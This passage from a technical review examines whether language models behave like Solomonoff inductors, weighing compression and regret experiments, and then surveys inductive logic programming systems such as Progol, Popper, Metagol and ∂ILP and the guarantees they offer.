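If the true source started with a weight of 2^(−1,000), the learner's total excess loss could not exceed 1,000 bits over the whole data set. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million sequences, so the excess would average less than 0.00002 bits per sequence. The ideal learner would thus identify the source almost at once, and nearly all its remaining loss would come from working out which program produced each string.

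The ideal learner would also remain universal after training. Every universal machine can run every program, so shifting weight among machines makes some programs less probable but excludes none. After training on millions of short computations, the learner could still recognise a pattern that takes a million steps to compute, given a long enough sequence. A transformer trained on BrainPhoque outputs has no such guarantee, even if it matches its target perfectly, because the target excludes every computation of more than 1,000 steps.

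Young acknowledges that his scheme is as incomputable as Solomonoff's and may be impractical to follow. For example, it treats every program separately, whereas he expects a practical learner to merge programs that make the same predictions and to build new ones from shared parts. The self-play learner's progress on addition, first copying, then getting the lower bits right, then the upper bits, might involve reusing parts in this way, but Cowsik and colleagues did not examine its internal workings.

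Larger models and more varied programs may extend the range of patterns a transformer can learn from its context. They cannot make it universal in Solomonoff's sense, because for any trained network, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the network fails to predict. The networks in these experiments failed on much more ordinary sequences, such as six bits in reverse order or a familiar Markov source that continued past symbol 256.

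## Do language models trained on text behave like Solomonoff inductors?

Some researchers hold that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction, although most transformers learn from human text rather than the outputs of random programs. The claim ranges from a loose analogy that no experiment could refute to a strict version that implies bounded regret, which researchers can measure.

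### The hypotheses of Young and Witbrock

In 2024 Young and Witbrock proposed that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than any other method of sequence prediction. They applied the idea to both in-context induction and training by gradient descent. But transformers had done badly on many tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy and on program outputs longer than those in training, so they added three weaker hypotheses. A transformer might be a Solomonoff inductor with limited memory, which could not run every program. It might be a Bayesian mixture over simpler machines, such as finite automata. Or gradient descent might find rules for simple machines sooner than rules that need a full Turing machine, and so give the simple ones much more weight.

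These hypotheses make different predictions. A mixture over finite automata could learn parity from examples, because a two-state automaton computes it, but it could never fully learn the language of a's followed by an equal number of b's, because an automaton with a fixed number of states can only count up to a fixed limit.

Young and Witbrock also suggest how a network might hold a mixture of programs. One could build a network of the same size for each program and average the networks' weights in proportion to the programs' probabilities. They concede that the averaged network would have to keep every program's memory in the same neurons. A more basic difficulty is that averaging weights does not average predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging those two networks sets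 both weights to 0, so the resulting network always returns 0.

Young and Witbrock's other argument uses the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone. They infer that a random network may contain something close to any program, and that training gives more weight to the useful ones. Even if they are right, a program's weight need not fall with its length as it does in Solomonoff induction.

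Young has since narrowed the claim. He now treats Solomonoff induction as a model of in-context induction only, and his hierarchical version as the ideal for training. He supports this with a 2024 finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models learn better when attention cannot cross from one training document to the next. His account predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that unrelated text distracts the model.

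### What Wan and Mei's theorem assumes

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction, and they present proofs of both.

Their construction turns a trained model into a family of programs. Arithmetic coding, a standard way of using a predictor to compress data, stores a text x in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on x. Each program consists of this code, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. A universal machine with the model's weights built in decodes x, then uses the seed to sample a continuation from the model. The programs therefore don't need to include the weights.

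Each of these programs prints output beginning with x, so each contributes to the universal prior M(x). Wan and Mei sum 2^(−length) over all the seeds to get a constructed prior, M̄(x). It cannot exceed M(x), because M(x) also includes every other program whose output begins with x. A lower log loss shortens the code and so raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

The predicted probability of a next token is M̄ for the text with that token added, divided by M̄ for the text without it. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8, adding that token makes the code 3 bits longer, which multiplies the sum by 1/8. The remaining factors are nearly the same for every token and cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constructed prior therefore makes the same predictions as the language model.

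This part of the argument works for any predictor, because arithmetic coding does. If a model gave every token the same probability, the constructed prior would too. To reach a conclusion about Solomonoff induction, Wan and Mei must also replace M with M̄ in the ratio. They write this as an approximation and give no bound on the error.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, identify this step as the one the conclusion depends on. A lower bound that rises during training may remain far below M. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the two priors are close.

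The two priors can differ enormously on the output of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits, including its secret key, prints a million bits. M gives the output a weight of at least 2^(−10,000), so the ideal inductor loses at most 10,000 bits in total and predicts most of the sequence almost perfectly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient model can predict the bits better than a coin flip, so a language model needs about a million bits to encode them, and M̄ is around 2^(−1,000,000).

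Building the weights into the machine also makes the machine long to describe, since a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes more than a trillion bits. By the invariance theorem, description lengths on this machine and an ordinary one still differ by at most a constant, but that constant could be about a trillion bits. Such a machine is far from the "natural" machines that Rathmanner and Hutter wanted.

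Zenil and colleagues also argue from the training objective. Log loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its training data, and the formula does not include program length. This is correct, but Grau-Moya and colleagues used the same objective on data drawn from a bounded universal prior, so the objective alone doesn't settle whether a model will behave like a Solomonoff inductor. For language models, the answer depends on the distribution of human text.

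Genewein and colleagues argue that text, computer code and mathematics come from so many different processes that training on them resembles training on a biased sample of program outputs. They acknowledge that no collection of human data covers the outputs of all programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem about biased sampling supports the comparison only loosely.

Wan and Mei also predicted from their theory that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those whose correct answers the model gives a low probability. Choosing such examples improved performance in classifying spam, emotions and news, especially for smaller models. Young explains the result by noting that an example reduces a machine's weight most when the machine gave it a low probability. But a surprising example isn't always informative, because a random string is equally improbable under every machine and leaves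 their relative weights unchanged. Many other theories of learning also imply that a learner gains more from its mistakes than from its successes, so the result is only weak evidence for Solomonoff's in particular.

### Compressing images and sound with a text model

The best-known evidence for general induction in language models comes from compression. Genewein and colleagues review an experiment by Delétang and colleagues (2024), who used the predictions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, to compress small patches of photographs and recordings of speech. They did not train the model further. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the model.

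| Data | Chinchilla | Format designed for such data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 48.0% | 61.7% (PNG) |
| Speech | 21.0% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

However, if the model's size is counted as part of the compressed output, every billion-parameter model that Delétang and colleagues tried did worse than standard compressors. At 16 bits per weight, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, while the data to be compressed took up one gigabyte. For each gigabyte of images, Chinchilla saves about 0.14 gigabytes more than PNG, which is roughly a thousandth of the model's own size.

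Which figure matters depends on the claim. To test whether training finds a short description of the data, the description's length has to include the weights. For in-context induction, the weights are more like background knowledge, so the raw figures are the relevant ones. A model trained only on text could not have stored the photographs, so it must have learned their regularities from the bytes already in its context.

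Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues later trained transformers with up to 20 million parameters that beat both general and specialised compressors on a gigabyte of data, even when the weights counted towards the compressed size. The transformers did so only on kinds of data they had trained on. Genewein and colleagues conclude that transfer to new kinds of data must appear between 20 million and a few billion parameters. The larger models also had different training data, so it is unclear whether size or data matters more.

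Zenil and colleagues object that good compression is a weak test of Solomonoff induction. Ordinary compressors save space by finding repeated strings, without considering any programs. A language model could also compress photographs without considering programs, because neighbouring bytes tend to be similar. A Solomonoff inductor would compress photographs well, but so would many predictors that have nothing like a universal prior.

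### GPT-2 on the outputs of random programs

A more direct test is to give a text-trained model the kind of data for which Solomonoff induction is optimal. A theoretical computer scientist tried this in a one-week project with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The project used 10,000 strings of 0s and 1s printed by random programs, drawn with an adapted version of the sampler by Grau-Moya and colleagues. The researcher separated the digits with commas and rescaled the models' probabilities for 0 and 1 to sum to one.

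All the GPT-2 models clearly beat Markov models fitted to another 10,000 such strings, and giving the Markov models a longer memory barely helped. A transformer trained specifically on program outputs did best, but not by much. It had trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues used, so the gap might have been wider after full training.

Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they may have had a slight advantage on long strings. If language models came closer to Solomonoff induction as they grew, we would expect them to improve more steadily with size. One possible explanation is that larger models have stronger priors about text, which take more evidence to override.

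The result is informative because nobody had trained GPT-2 for the task. But most of the strings were short, and random programs mostly print simple patterns, so a model could get a good average score largely by recognising repetition. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 was doing anything like weighting programs by their length.

### A comparison with simple counting

Zenil and colleagues tested for bounded regret, which every mixture has relative to each of its components. They started with a class of 177,591 programs, small enough to compute the exact mixture. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single digit or a block of up to five digits, and the rest apply a fixed rule to the previous one or two digits to get the next. "Always 1" takes 3.58 bits to describe and a rule based on two previous digits takes 20.43, so the first has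 about 117,000 times the weight of the second.

They added the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a very simple predictor, to this mixture. It adds one half to each digit's count, as context tree weighting does, and assigns probabilities in proportion to the totals. After 0101, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 2.5/5.5 each, or about 0.45, and gives 2 about 0.09. Its predictions don't depend on the digits' order, so it can't detect the alternation.

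If the counting rule has a weight of one tenth, the mixture can fall at most log2(10), or 3.32, bits behind it on any sequence. Zenil and colleagues used this allowance and measured how far each language model fell behind the counting rule after 24 digits, on the test sequence that was worst for that model.

All 26 models exceeded the allowance. The best model fell behind by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. The table shows some of the groups. Qwen models come from Alibaba, Gemma from Google and Ministral from Mistral. Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight.

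| Models | Parameters | Median bits behind the counting rule (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, several sizes | 0.8 to 27 billion | 35 (4 to 55) |
| Qwen3.6, one model at several precisions | 35 billion | 36 (35 to 39) |
| Qwen3, one model at three stages of training | 30 billion | 7 (7 to 8) |
| Gemma 4, several sizes | 2 to 31 billion | 92 (39 to 125) |
| Gemma 4, one model at several precisions | 31 billion | 123 (121 to 128) |
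| Ministral 3, one model at three stages of training | 14 billion | 6 (5 to 7) |

A median of 36.5 bits is a poor result, worse than always giving each digit a probability of one third. A predictor that did that would lose 38.0 bits over 24 digits. The counting rule loses at least 5.6 bits, which happens when all the digits are the same, so the gap between the two is never more than 32.4 bits. To do worse, a model has to give high probabilities to the wrong digits. If it treats random digits as a pattern and gives a probability of only 0.0005 to the digit that comes next, it loses 11 bits, and four such mistakes add up to 44.

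The median deserves some caution because some of the 26 models are versions of the same model at different precisions or stages of training, so they are not independent tests. One 35-billion-parameter model appears several times, with scores between 35 and 39, right at the median.

The 3.32-bit allowance is also stricter than Solomonoff induction requires. It comes from choosing a weight of one tenth for the counting rule. If the shortest program for that rule took 50 bits on some universal machine, a Solomonoff inductor on that machine could fall up to 50 bits behind without breaking its guarantee. Zenil and colleagues accept that a language model might satisfy such a guarantee with a larger constant.

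The guarantee requires the gap to stop growing, so the group extended the sequences to 256 digits. For the three models closest to the allowance, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits. For three others, it kept growing roughly in proportion to the sequence length raised to a power between 0.26 and 0.59. At a power of 0.5, quadrupling the length would double the gap. This growth is better evidence against those three models than their 24-digit scores, although the gap could still level off beyond 256 digits.

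Zenil and colleagues also checked whether each model's predictions could come from any weighted mixture of their 177,591 programs. They rejected this in 80 of 91 tests, and the other 11 were too noisy to decide. But true Solomonoff induction would fail the same check. After a long run of 0s, every program in the class that fits the run prints another 0, whereas the universal prior includes programs that switch to 1.

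### An experiment with 48 hidden programs

The same paper describes a smaller experiment on continuing bit sequences. The group listed 11,250 programs, chose 48 as targets, and showed each method the first 16 bits of a target's output before asking it to predict the next 64. A small transformer got 54.4% of the bits right, barely better than guessing. A method that averaged all the listed programs consistent with the 16 bits got 74.8%.

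This comparison provides very little evidence about large language models. The transformer had two layers and was trained from random weights on only the 16 bits it was given, while the search methods were given a list that included the right answer. Zenil and colleagues describe the transformer as a controlled baseline, not a stand-in for a frontier model.

The experiment doesn't support Solomonoff's weighting either. The method that scored 74.8% gave all the consistent programs equal weight, while weighting them by length scored 65.4%. A preference for short programs helps only if short programs are more likely to be the source, but the group chose equal numbers of targets from four families of programs.

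Zenil and colleagues also use this experiment to argue that good compression does not lead to good extrapolation. Context tree weighting had a much lower loss than the transformer (0.81 bits per symbol compared with 6.89) but was no better at continuing the sequences. However, guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol, which is within the margin of error for 0.81. Neither method clearly compressed the sequences, so the comparison does not test whether good compression leads to good extrapolation.

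### How much the digit test can establish

The main test with 26 models has a different weakness, its unusual input. The models received bare digits after a marker for the start of a document, with no instructions and no spaces. One model put up to 83% of its probability on tokens other than the three digits. The test discards that share and rescales the rest. The three models whose gap levelled off also put the most probability on other tokens, so their better scores may partly reflect the rescaling.

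The format also changed the results of another measure. Zenil and colleagues scored each model by how its losses varied with the description length of the source, on a scale where 0 represents the exact mixture and 1 the counting rule. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 2.47 on bare digits and −1.74 when each digit was followed by a space. They therefore do not claim that model size affects this measure. A Solomonoff inductor would also have to learn the format, but the extra loss from doing so would be bounded.

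The test also reads each prediction from a single pass, so even the models that had been trained to reason in writing had no opportunity to list candidate rules and check them against the digits. Zenil and colleagues say that their measurements do not apply to systems in which a language model is one part of a larger search over programs. The measurements also do not cover models larger than 35 billion parameters. The method needs the full table of token probabilities, which in practice limits it to models that researchers can run themselves.

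The group has a stake in the outcome. Zenil helped develop the Coding Theorem Method, which estimates the universal prior by running many small programs, and the paper recommends it as a better route to Solomonoff induction. The measurements come from a companion paper by the same three people, who have released the code and the list of models so others can check the numbers. On the other side, Genewein and colleagues are largely reviewing their own work.

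The weaker of the seven hypotheses fit these results best. Text-trained models pick up regularities in photographs, speech and program outputs, which a predictor made only for text would not do. But on plain digits, many of them predict patterns that aren't there and do worse than a rule that only counts digits. For some models, the gap was still growing at 256 digits. These results are consistent with a mixture over fairly simple patterns, shaped by the statistics of text, in which the hypothesis "these digits are random" starts with very little weight.

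Zenil and colleagues propose a sharper test, using sequences that ordinary statistical methods compress equally well but that come from programs of very different lengths. A predictor with a universal prior should do much better on the sequences with short programs, whereas one that relies on repetition and local statistics should do about equally well on all of them.

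## How does inductive logic programming find rules, and what can it guarantee?

Researchers can only infer from a transformer's predictions whether it prefers short programs. An ILP system writes its hypothesis as a list of logical rules, so anyone can measure its length, and some systems can prove that no shorter hypothesis fits the data. However, a person has to decide in advance which rules the system may consider.

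### Facts, rules and the exact task

Take a family with one person in each of four generations. Three facts describe it:

parent(ann, bob), parent(bob, carol), parent(carol, dan)

The first means that Ann is a parent of Bob. A rule has a conclusion, an arrow that stands for "if", and a list of conditions that must all hold:

grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

The capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. Rules with a single conclusion are a kind of Horn clause. This restriction greatly reduces the computation needed for proofs. It excludes statements such as "Ann or Bob is Dan's grandparent", but Horn clauses can still express any computation if they can build structures such as lists.

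A set of facts and rules entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation where all the facts and rules are true. The three facts and the rule entail grandparent(ann, carol), with Bob as C.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the most common ILP task in these terms. The user supplies background knowledge B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples. The system must find a hypothesis H, a set of rules from some permitted space, that meets two conditions:

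- H is complete, which means that B and H together entail every positive example.
- H is consistent, which means that B and H together entail no negative example.

In the family example, B consists of the three parent facts. The positive examples are grandparent(ann, carol) and grandparent(bob, dan). The negative example is grandparent(ann, dan), which is false because Ann is Dan's great-grandmother. The rule above is complete and consistent, but so is a hypothesis that lists the two positive examples as facts. That hypothesis would be useless for any other family, so an ILP system, like every inductive learner, also needs a preference among the hypotheses that fit.

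### Generalising from pairs of examples

Most search methods rely on ordering hypotheses by generality. One hypothesis is more general than another if it entails everything that the other entails. No procedure can always decide whether one clause entails another, so systems use a stricter test called subsumption, due to Gordon Plotkin. A rule subsumes a second rule if substituting for its variables turns it into the second rule or part of it. For example, "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of B" subsumes any rule that only adds conditions to it.

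In 1971 Plotkin also showed how to compute the least general generalisation of two clauses, which is the most specific clause that is more general than both. The method compares the two clauses piece by piece, keeps what is identical and replaces each mismatched pair with a variable, using the same variable each time the same pair appears.

To apply it to the two positive examples, we write each as a rule whose conditions are the three parent facts. The conclusions grandparent(ann, carol) and grandparent(bob, dan) combine to grandparent(A, B), where A stands for the pair Ann and Bob, and B for the pair Carol and Dan. We then pair every condition of the first rule with every condition of the second, which gives nine combinations. Combining parent(ann, bob) with parent(bob, carol) gives parent(A, C), where C stands for the pair Bob and Carol. Combining parent(bob, carol) with parent(carol,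 dan) gives parent(C, B). Of the other seven combinations, three only repeat known facts and four concern people with no link to A or B, so we can drop them all, which leaves the grandparent rule.

Golem, a system from 1990, works this way. Such bottom-up methods are usually fast because the examples drive the search. However, the intermediate clauses grow quickly. Two rules with 100 conditions each can produce 10,000 combinations. According to Cropper and Dumančić, these methods also tend to return unnecessarily long hypotheses and have trouble with recursive rules.

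### Adding conditions one at a time

Ross Quinlan's FOIL, also from 1990, searches from the top down. It starts with a rule that has no conditions, under which everyone is everyone's grandparent, and adds conditions to exclude the negative examples. When a rule is good enough, FOIL sets aside the positive examples the rule covers and starts another rule for the rest.

A step-by-step search can stall on the family example. Adding parent(A, C) requires A to have a child. Ann and Bob both have children, so the rule still covers both positive examples and the negative one. Adding parent(C, B) instead requires B to have a parent, which doesn't help either because Carol and Dan both do. Only the two conditions together exclude the negative example, so a search that keeps a condition only when it improves the score would reject each of them. Gradient descent has the same difficulty with parity,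 where partial progress towards the right rule doesn't lower the loss. Cropper and Dumančić describe this weakness in TILDE, a related system that builds decision trees from logical conditions. The usual remedy is to try several conditions at once, which requires more computation.

Stephen Muggleton's Progol (1995) first works out which conditions could possibly matter. It picks one positive example and constructs the most specific permitted rule that explains it, known as the bottom clause. This step is called inverse entailment because it reasons backwards from an example to a rule that would entail it. For grandparent(ann, carol), the bottom clause is

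grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, B), parent(B, D)

The last condition is there because Carol has a child. Any rule that explains the example must be more general than this one, so Progol can build its candidates from these three conditions. Including or omitting each condition gives only eight candidates, one of which is the correct rule. Progol searches them from general to specific and uses the other examples to score each one.

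Aleph, a later system based on Progol, is still among the most popular in the field. Because Progol and Aleph build a program one rule at a time, neither can guarantee that the whole program is the smallest possible.

### Giving the search to a solver

Newer systems treat choosing a whole program as a single problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. ASPAL (2011) lists every permitted rule and gives each one an on/off variable. A solver then finds the smallest set of rules to turn on that makes the program complete and consistent.

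ILASP builds on this idea and learns programs in a richer language that allows exceptions and constraints. An exception can make a rule much shorter. "Birds fly unless they are penguins" takes one rule, but without "unless" it would have to list the kinds of bird that fly. ILASP has learned the rules of Sudoku in this language. Both systems list every possible rule before they start, so they perform poorly when rules have many conditions.

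*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduces Popper, a system that avoids making the list. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeats three steps: a solver generates a program that satisfies the current constraints, a Prolog interpreter tests the program on the examples, and any failure becomes a new constraint that removes other programs from the search. It tries programs in order of size, measured in literals, with each conclusion and each condition counting as one.

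The table shows this loop on the grandparent task. It includes only rules whose conditions contain both A and B, an optional restriction in Popper.

| Conditions for grandparent(A, B) | Positive examples covered | Negative example covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent(A, B) | 0 of 2 | No | Too specific, so discard all its specialisations |
| parent(B, A) | 0 of 2 | No | Too specific, so discard all its specialisations |
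| parent(A, C), parent(D, B) | 2 of 2 | Yes | Too general, so discard all its generalisations |
| parent(A, C), parent(C, B) | 2 of 2 | No | Accept |

The first candidate misses Ann and Carol because Ann is not Carol's parent. Adding conditions to a rule never makes it cover new cases, so no specialisation of this candidate can cover Ann and Carol either. Four variables give 16 possible parent conditions and 120 ways to choose two of them. After the first two failures, the system can discard 29 of those pairs without testing them.

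The first two candidates also cover no positive examples. In a program without recursion or invented concepts, such a rule adds nothing useful, and neither do its specialisations. The program would be smaller without them, so Popper also discards any such program that contains one.

The third candidate requires only that A has a child and B has a parent, so it wrongly makes Ann a grandparent of Dan. Adding rules to a program never removes a conclusion, so every program that contains this rule makes the same mistake and can be ruled out. The rule's specialisations remain candidates, and one of them is the correct rule, which requires A's child and B's parent to be the same person.

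### Recursion and invented concepts

A recursive rule uses its own conclusion as a condition. Ancestors need one:

ancestor(A, B) ← parent(A, B)

ancestor(A, B) ← parent(A, C), ancestor(C, B)

Two rules cover any number of generations. Without recursion, a program would need a separate rule for parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on, and it would fail on the first family deeper than those in its examples. Recursion gives an ILP system the length generalisation that Delétang and colleagues' transformers lacked. Once the system has found the right recursive program, that program works on inputs longer than the training examples, limited only by running time.

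Finding such a program is harder. FOIL, Progol and Aleph learn one rule at a time, and to learn a recursive definition they need examples of both the base case (a parent) and the recursive case. Systems that search over whole programs place fewer requirements on the examples. Cropper and Dumančić report that, from a handful of examples, Popper can learn a program that drops the last element of a list of any length.

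Predicate invention lets a system define concepts that the user did not supply. Suppose the background knowledge has mother and father but not parent. A grandparent program then needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with 12 literals in total. A system that can invent a concept needs only seven:

new(A, B) ← father(A, B)

new(A, B) ← mother(A, B)

grandparent(A, B) ← new(A, C), new(C, B)

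The invented concept is in effect "parent", though it isn't labelled as such. It saves more literals on larger tasks. Defining great-grandparents would take 32 literals without it and 8 with it.

Metagol, a system from the 2010s, learns programs like this from templates called metarules. One template is P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B), where P, Q and R stand for relations that Metagol has to choose. Metagol tries to prove each positive example and fills in the templates as the proof requires. If no existing relation fits, it invents one and tries to define it. It looks for a program with one rule, then two, and so on, so the first program it finds has the fewest possible rules.

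Metagol can also learn to define even numbers by inventing the concept of an odd number. It learns that zero is even, that a number is even if its predecessor is odd, and that a number is odd if its predecessor is even. The two concepts work like the two positions of the switch that computes the parity of a string.

A learner can also add the concepts it invents to its background knowledge and use them in other tasks. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2014), Metagol learned 17 text-editing tasks and reused earlier solutions in later ones. It could solve three of the tasks only with this reuse. Another system, Knorf, rewrites accumulated knowledge around new concepts, which can cut the number of literals in that knowledge by half or more. Both results fit the idea of conditional complexity, in which a rule is shorter when the learner already has the right concepts.

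### Learning when some labels are wrong

The task definition requires a perfect fit, so a single mislabelled example can rule out the correct program. The usual solution is to minimise a form of description length, which is the size of a program plus a measure of its errors. MaxSynth, which builds on Popper, minimises the number of literals plus the number of examples the program gets wrong.

Suppose a larger family supplies 20 positive examples, one of which has the grandparent and grandchild swapped. The three-literal grandparent rule gets that example wrong, so its literals and errors total 3 + 1 = 4. If the system may not write rules about named individuals, covering the swapped example takes at least one more rule of at least two literals, which brings the total to 5 or more. The system minimizes this total, so it accepts the error. If three examples broke the rule and one extra two-literal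 rule covered them all, the total would be 6 without the extra rule and 5 with it, so the system would add the rule.

Errors in the data also weaken Popper's pruning. A candidate that misses one positive example, or one of its specialisations, may now be the best program available, so the system can't discard them all. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes a noise-tolerant Popper that relies on "banish" constraints, each of which removes only the program that failed. A system can still prune more broadly if it tracks each program's penalty. A specialisation can't cover a positive example that the original missed, so if a candidate misses ten, every specialisation has a penalty above ten. Once the system finds any program with a penalty of ten or less, it can discard all those specialisations.

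*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) describes traditional ILP methods as sensitive to noise. Cropper and Dumančić call it a common misconception that ILP can't handle mislabelled examples, since most systems accept imperfect fits and one version of ILASP provably finds the program with the best coverage. But they concede that most systems assume the background knowledge contains no errors, which is seldom true of real data.

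### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Cropper and Morel prove that Popper returns a smallest complete and consistent program whenever its hypothesis space contains one. This holds because the space is finite, the solver can generate every program in it, Popper tries smaller programs first, and no constraint removes a smallest solution.

The theorem requires that every program in the space eventually stops. No algorithm can check this for every logic program, for the same reason that none can compute Solomonoff's prior. Datalog, a restricted language without lists or other nested structures, guarantees termination but can't express every computation. When Cropper and Morel learned programs that operate on lists, they instead set a time limit and assumed that any correct program would finish within it.

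The guarantee also covers only a program's size, not whether the smallest program that fits the examples is likely to be right on new ones. Cropper and Dumančić cite Pedro Domingos's argument that this form of Ockham's razor, taken literally, is false. Counting the programs gives a more modest reason to trust one that fits. If the space holds N programs, one of them is correct, and the examples are independent draws from one source, then (ln N + ln 20)/0.1 examples are enough for 95% confidence that any program that fits them all is at least 90% accurate.

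The number of possible programs depends heavily on what the user allows. Cropper and Morel give a formula for the maximum. The table shows the results for programs with at most two rules, where each rule has at most two conditions and four variables, and every relation links two things.

| Background relations | Possible programs | Examples sufficient for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.4 million | 177 |
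| 10 | about 21 billion | 268 |

Adding nine relations makes the search space about 9,000 times larger but raises the number of examples needed by only half. Broadening the space in ILP therefore increases search time much more than it increases the need for data. The figures of 177 and 268 examples are worst-case limits, and a particular task may need far fewer. Three examples were enough for the grandparent rule because the restrictions left few small programs to reject.

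Pruning lets Popper search spaces that are far too large to list. Two of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules. In published tests of ProSynth, which starts from a full list of candidates, the largest set had 1,000. Cropper and Morel report that the learned constraints drastically reduced the search and that Popper could beat older systems in both accuracy and speed on simple games, robot strategies and list problems. Popper remains a standard baseline. *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compares language models with Popper, which was given time limits of 10 to 800 seconds per data set.

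The smallest program may also be slow to run. For the task of finding a repeated element in a list, Metagol produced a short program that compares every element with all the later ones, which takes about n² steps on a list of n elements. Metaopt, a variant that minimises running time instead, found a longer program that sorts the list and then compares neighbours, which takes about n log n steps.

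### Results in chemistry, biology and robotics

ILP suits chemistry and biology because molecules and reaction networks consist of relations between parts. In 1992 King and colleagues used Golem to study how the structure of a drug affects its activity. The examples were pairs of drugs in which one was more active than the other, and the background knowledge described the chemical groups attached at each position. One learned rule predicts that drug A is more active than drug B under these conditions:

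- B has no added groups at positions 4 and 5, and its group at position 3 has a flexibility above 6.
- A's group at position 3 is less flexible than B's, has a polarisability of 1 and has a hydrogen-donor value of 0.

A chemist can compare such a rule with existing theory or design a compound to test it. Other groups have used ILP to predict which molecules cause mutations, identify structural features that suggest a chemical causes cancer, and infer from ecological data which species eat which.

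The Robot Scientist project connected ILP to laboratory equipment. The system generated hypotheses about which genes and enzymes are involved in yeast metabolism, designed and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Cropper and Dumančić credit it with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently, a result published in 2009.

ILP can also learn from little data. After five episodes of 30 actions each, a robotics system that combined ILP with reinforcement learning built a usable model of how to clear a table while people kept bringing more dishes. Cropper and Dumančić mention systems that learned a program from a single example.

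This record, which is mainly a list of successes, comes from a survey by two ILP researchers, one of whom helped to build both Metagol and Popper. The survey also reports failures. More than 100 ILP systems appeared in the field's first two decades, but researchers could meaningfully use only a handful of them. No method of predicate invention was yet good enough to perform well on a collection of board games and puzzles where the task is to learn the rules from observed play. The written rules of Connect Four, for example, define lines in terms of rows, columns and diagonals. Without those intermediate concepts, the program a system must find can be many times longer.

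### What people have to supply

The language bias causes much of the practical difficulty. If it is too loose, the search never finishes, and if it is too tight, it excludes the correct program. For example, if the user leaves out the recursive template, Metagol can't learn a program that works on lists of every length. Cropper and Dumančić write that Metagol is "almost useless" without suitable templates, which users often can't provide. Systems such as Aleph instead need the user to declare which relations may appear in a rule and what types of argument they take, and one wrong type often makes the search fail.

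Choosing background knowledge involves a similar trade-off. A system with no relation for the tail of a list may be unable to express "last element" unless it can invent the missing concept. But each irrelevant relation enlarges the search. This is a problem for ILP systems meant to keep learning, because every solved task adds relations to the background knowledge and slows the next search. A general inducer would have to handle thousands of concepts, and there has been little ILP research on how to choose the relevant ones.

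Most systems also need their input in symbolic form. They can't use a photograph or a recording until something else turns it into facts such as contains(image1, triangle). The same is true of text, unless the task only requires treating it as a sequence of characters.

Inductive logic programming also handles probabilistic regularities poorly. An ordinary logical rule can't represent a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, because the rule either entails heads or doesn't. Extensions of logic programming such as ProbLog attach probabilities to facts and conclusions. Learning in such a language means finding the rules and their probabilities together, and only a few systems attempt it.

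### Differentiable rules and the Apperception Engine

Differentiable ILP, or ∂ILP (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018), replaces the search with gradient descent. Systems of this kind keep all the candidate rules at once and give each an adjustable weight. Each conclusion then has a degree of support instead of being simply true or false, and that degree depends on the weights of the rules that entail it. Training raises the support for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones. In the family example, this would strengthen the rule with parent(A, C), parent(C, B) and weaken the others until a person could read off the strongest rule.

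Because its facts can also have values between 0 and 1, ∂ILP tolerates ambiguous input, and Evans and Grefenstette used it with images of handwritten digits. But it is much narrower than ILP in general. It needs templates for its rules and works only with a finite list of background facts. Like other neural systems of this kind, it learns only short programs, with perhaps two rules of two literals each. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best weights, so ∂ILP lacks Popper's guarantee.

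The Apperception Engine (Evans and colleagues, 2021) reduces the need for hand-written background knowledge. From a sequence of observations, it looks for rules that explain how each state leads to the next, and it may introduce unobserved objects and relations. It uses general constraints instead of knowledge of a specific domain. For example, chains of relations must connect all the objects in an explanation, which excludes theories made of unrelated fragments. It handled rhythms, simple nursery tunes, partly hidden images and the number and letter sequences found in intelligence tests. According to Cropper and Dumančić, it performed at a human level. However, it works only on small, finite domains because it turns each task into one very large problem for a solver.

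Phua's Neural Rule Inducer does not have to start again for every task. It is a neural network trained on millions of examples of random logical formulas, much as TabPFN is trained on synthetic tables. Given a new table of yes-or-no features, it selects conditions by statistical properties, such as how often each feature is true among the positive examples, and outputs a readable rule without further training. Its rules combine the features of a single case, so it could not express the grandparent rule, which links three people. Phua offers no formal guarantee that the learned method transfers to new tasks.

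### ILP on the four tests

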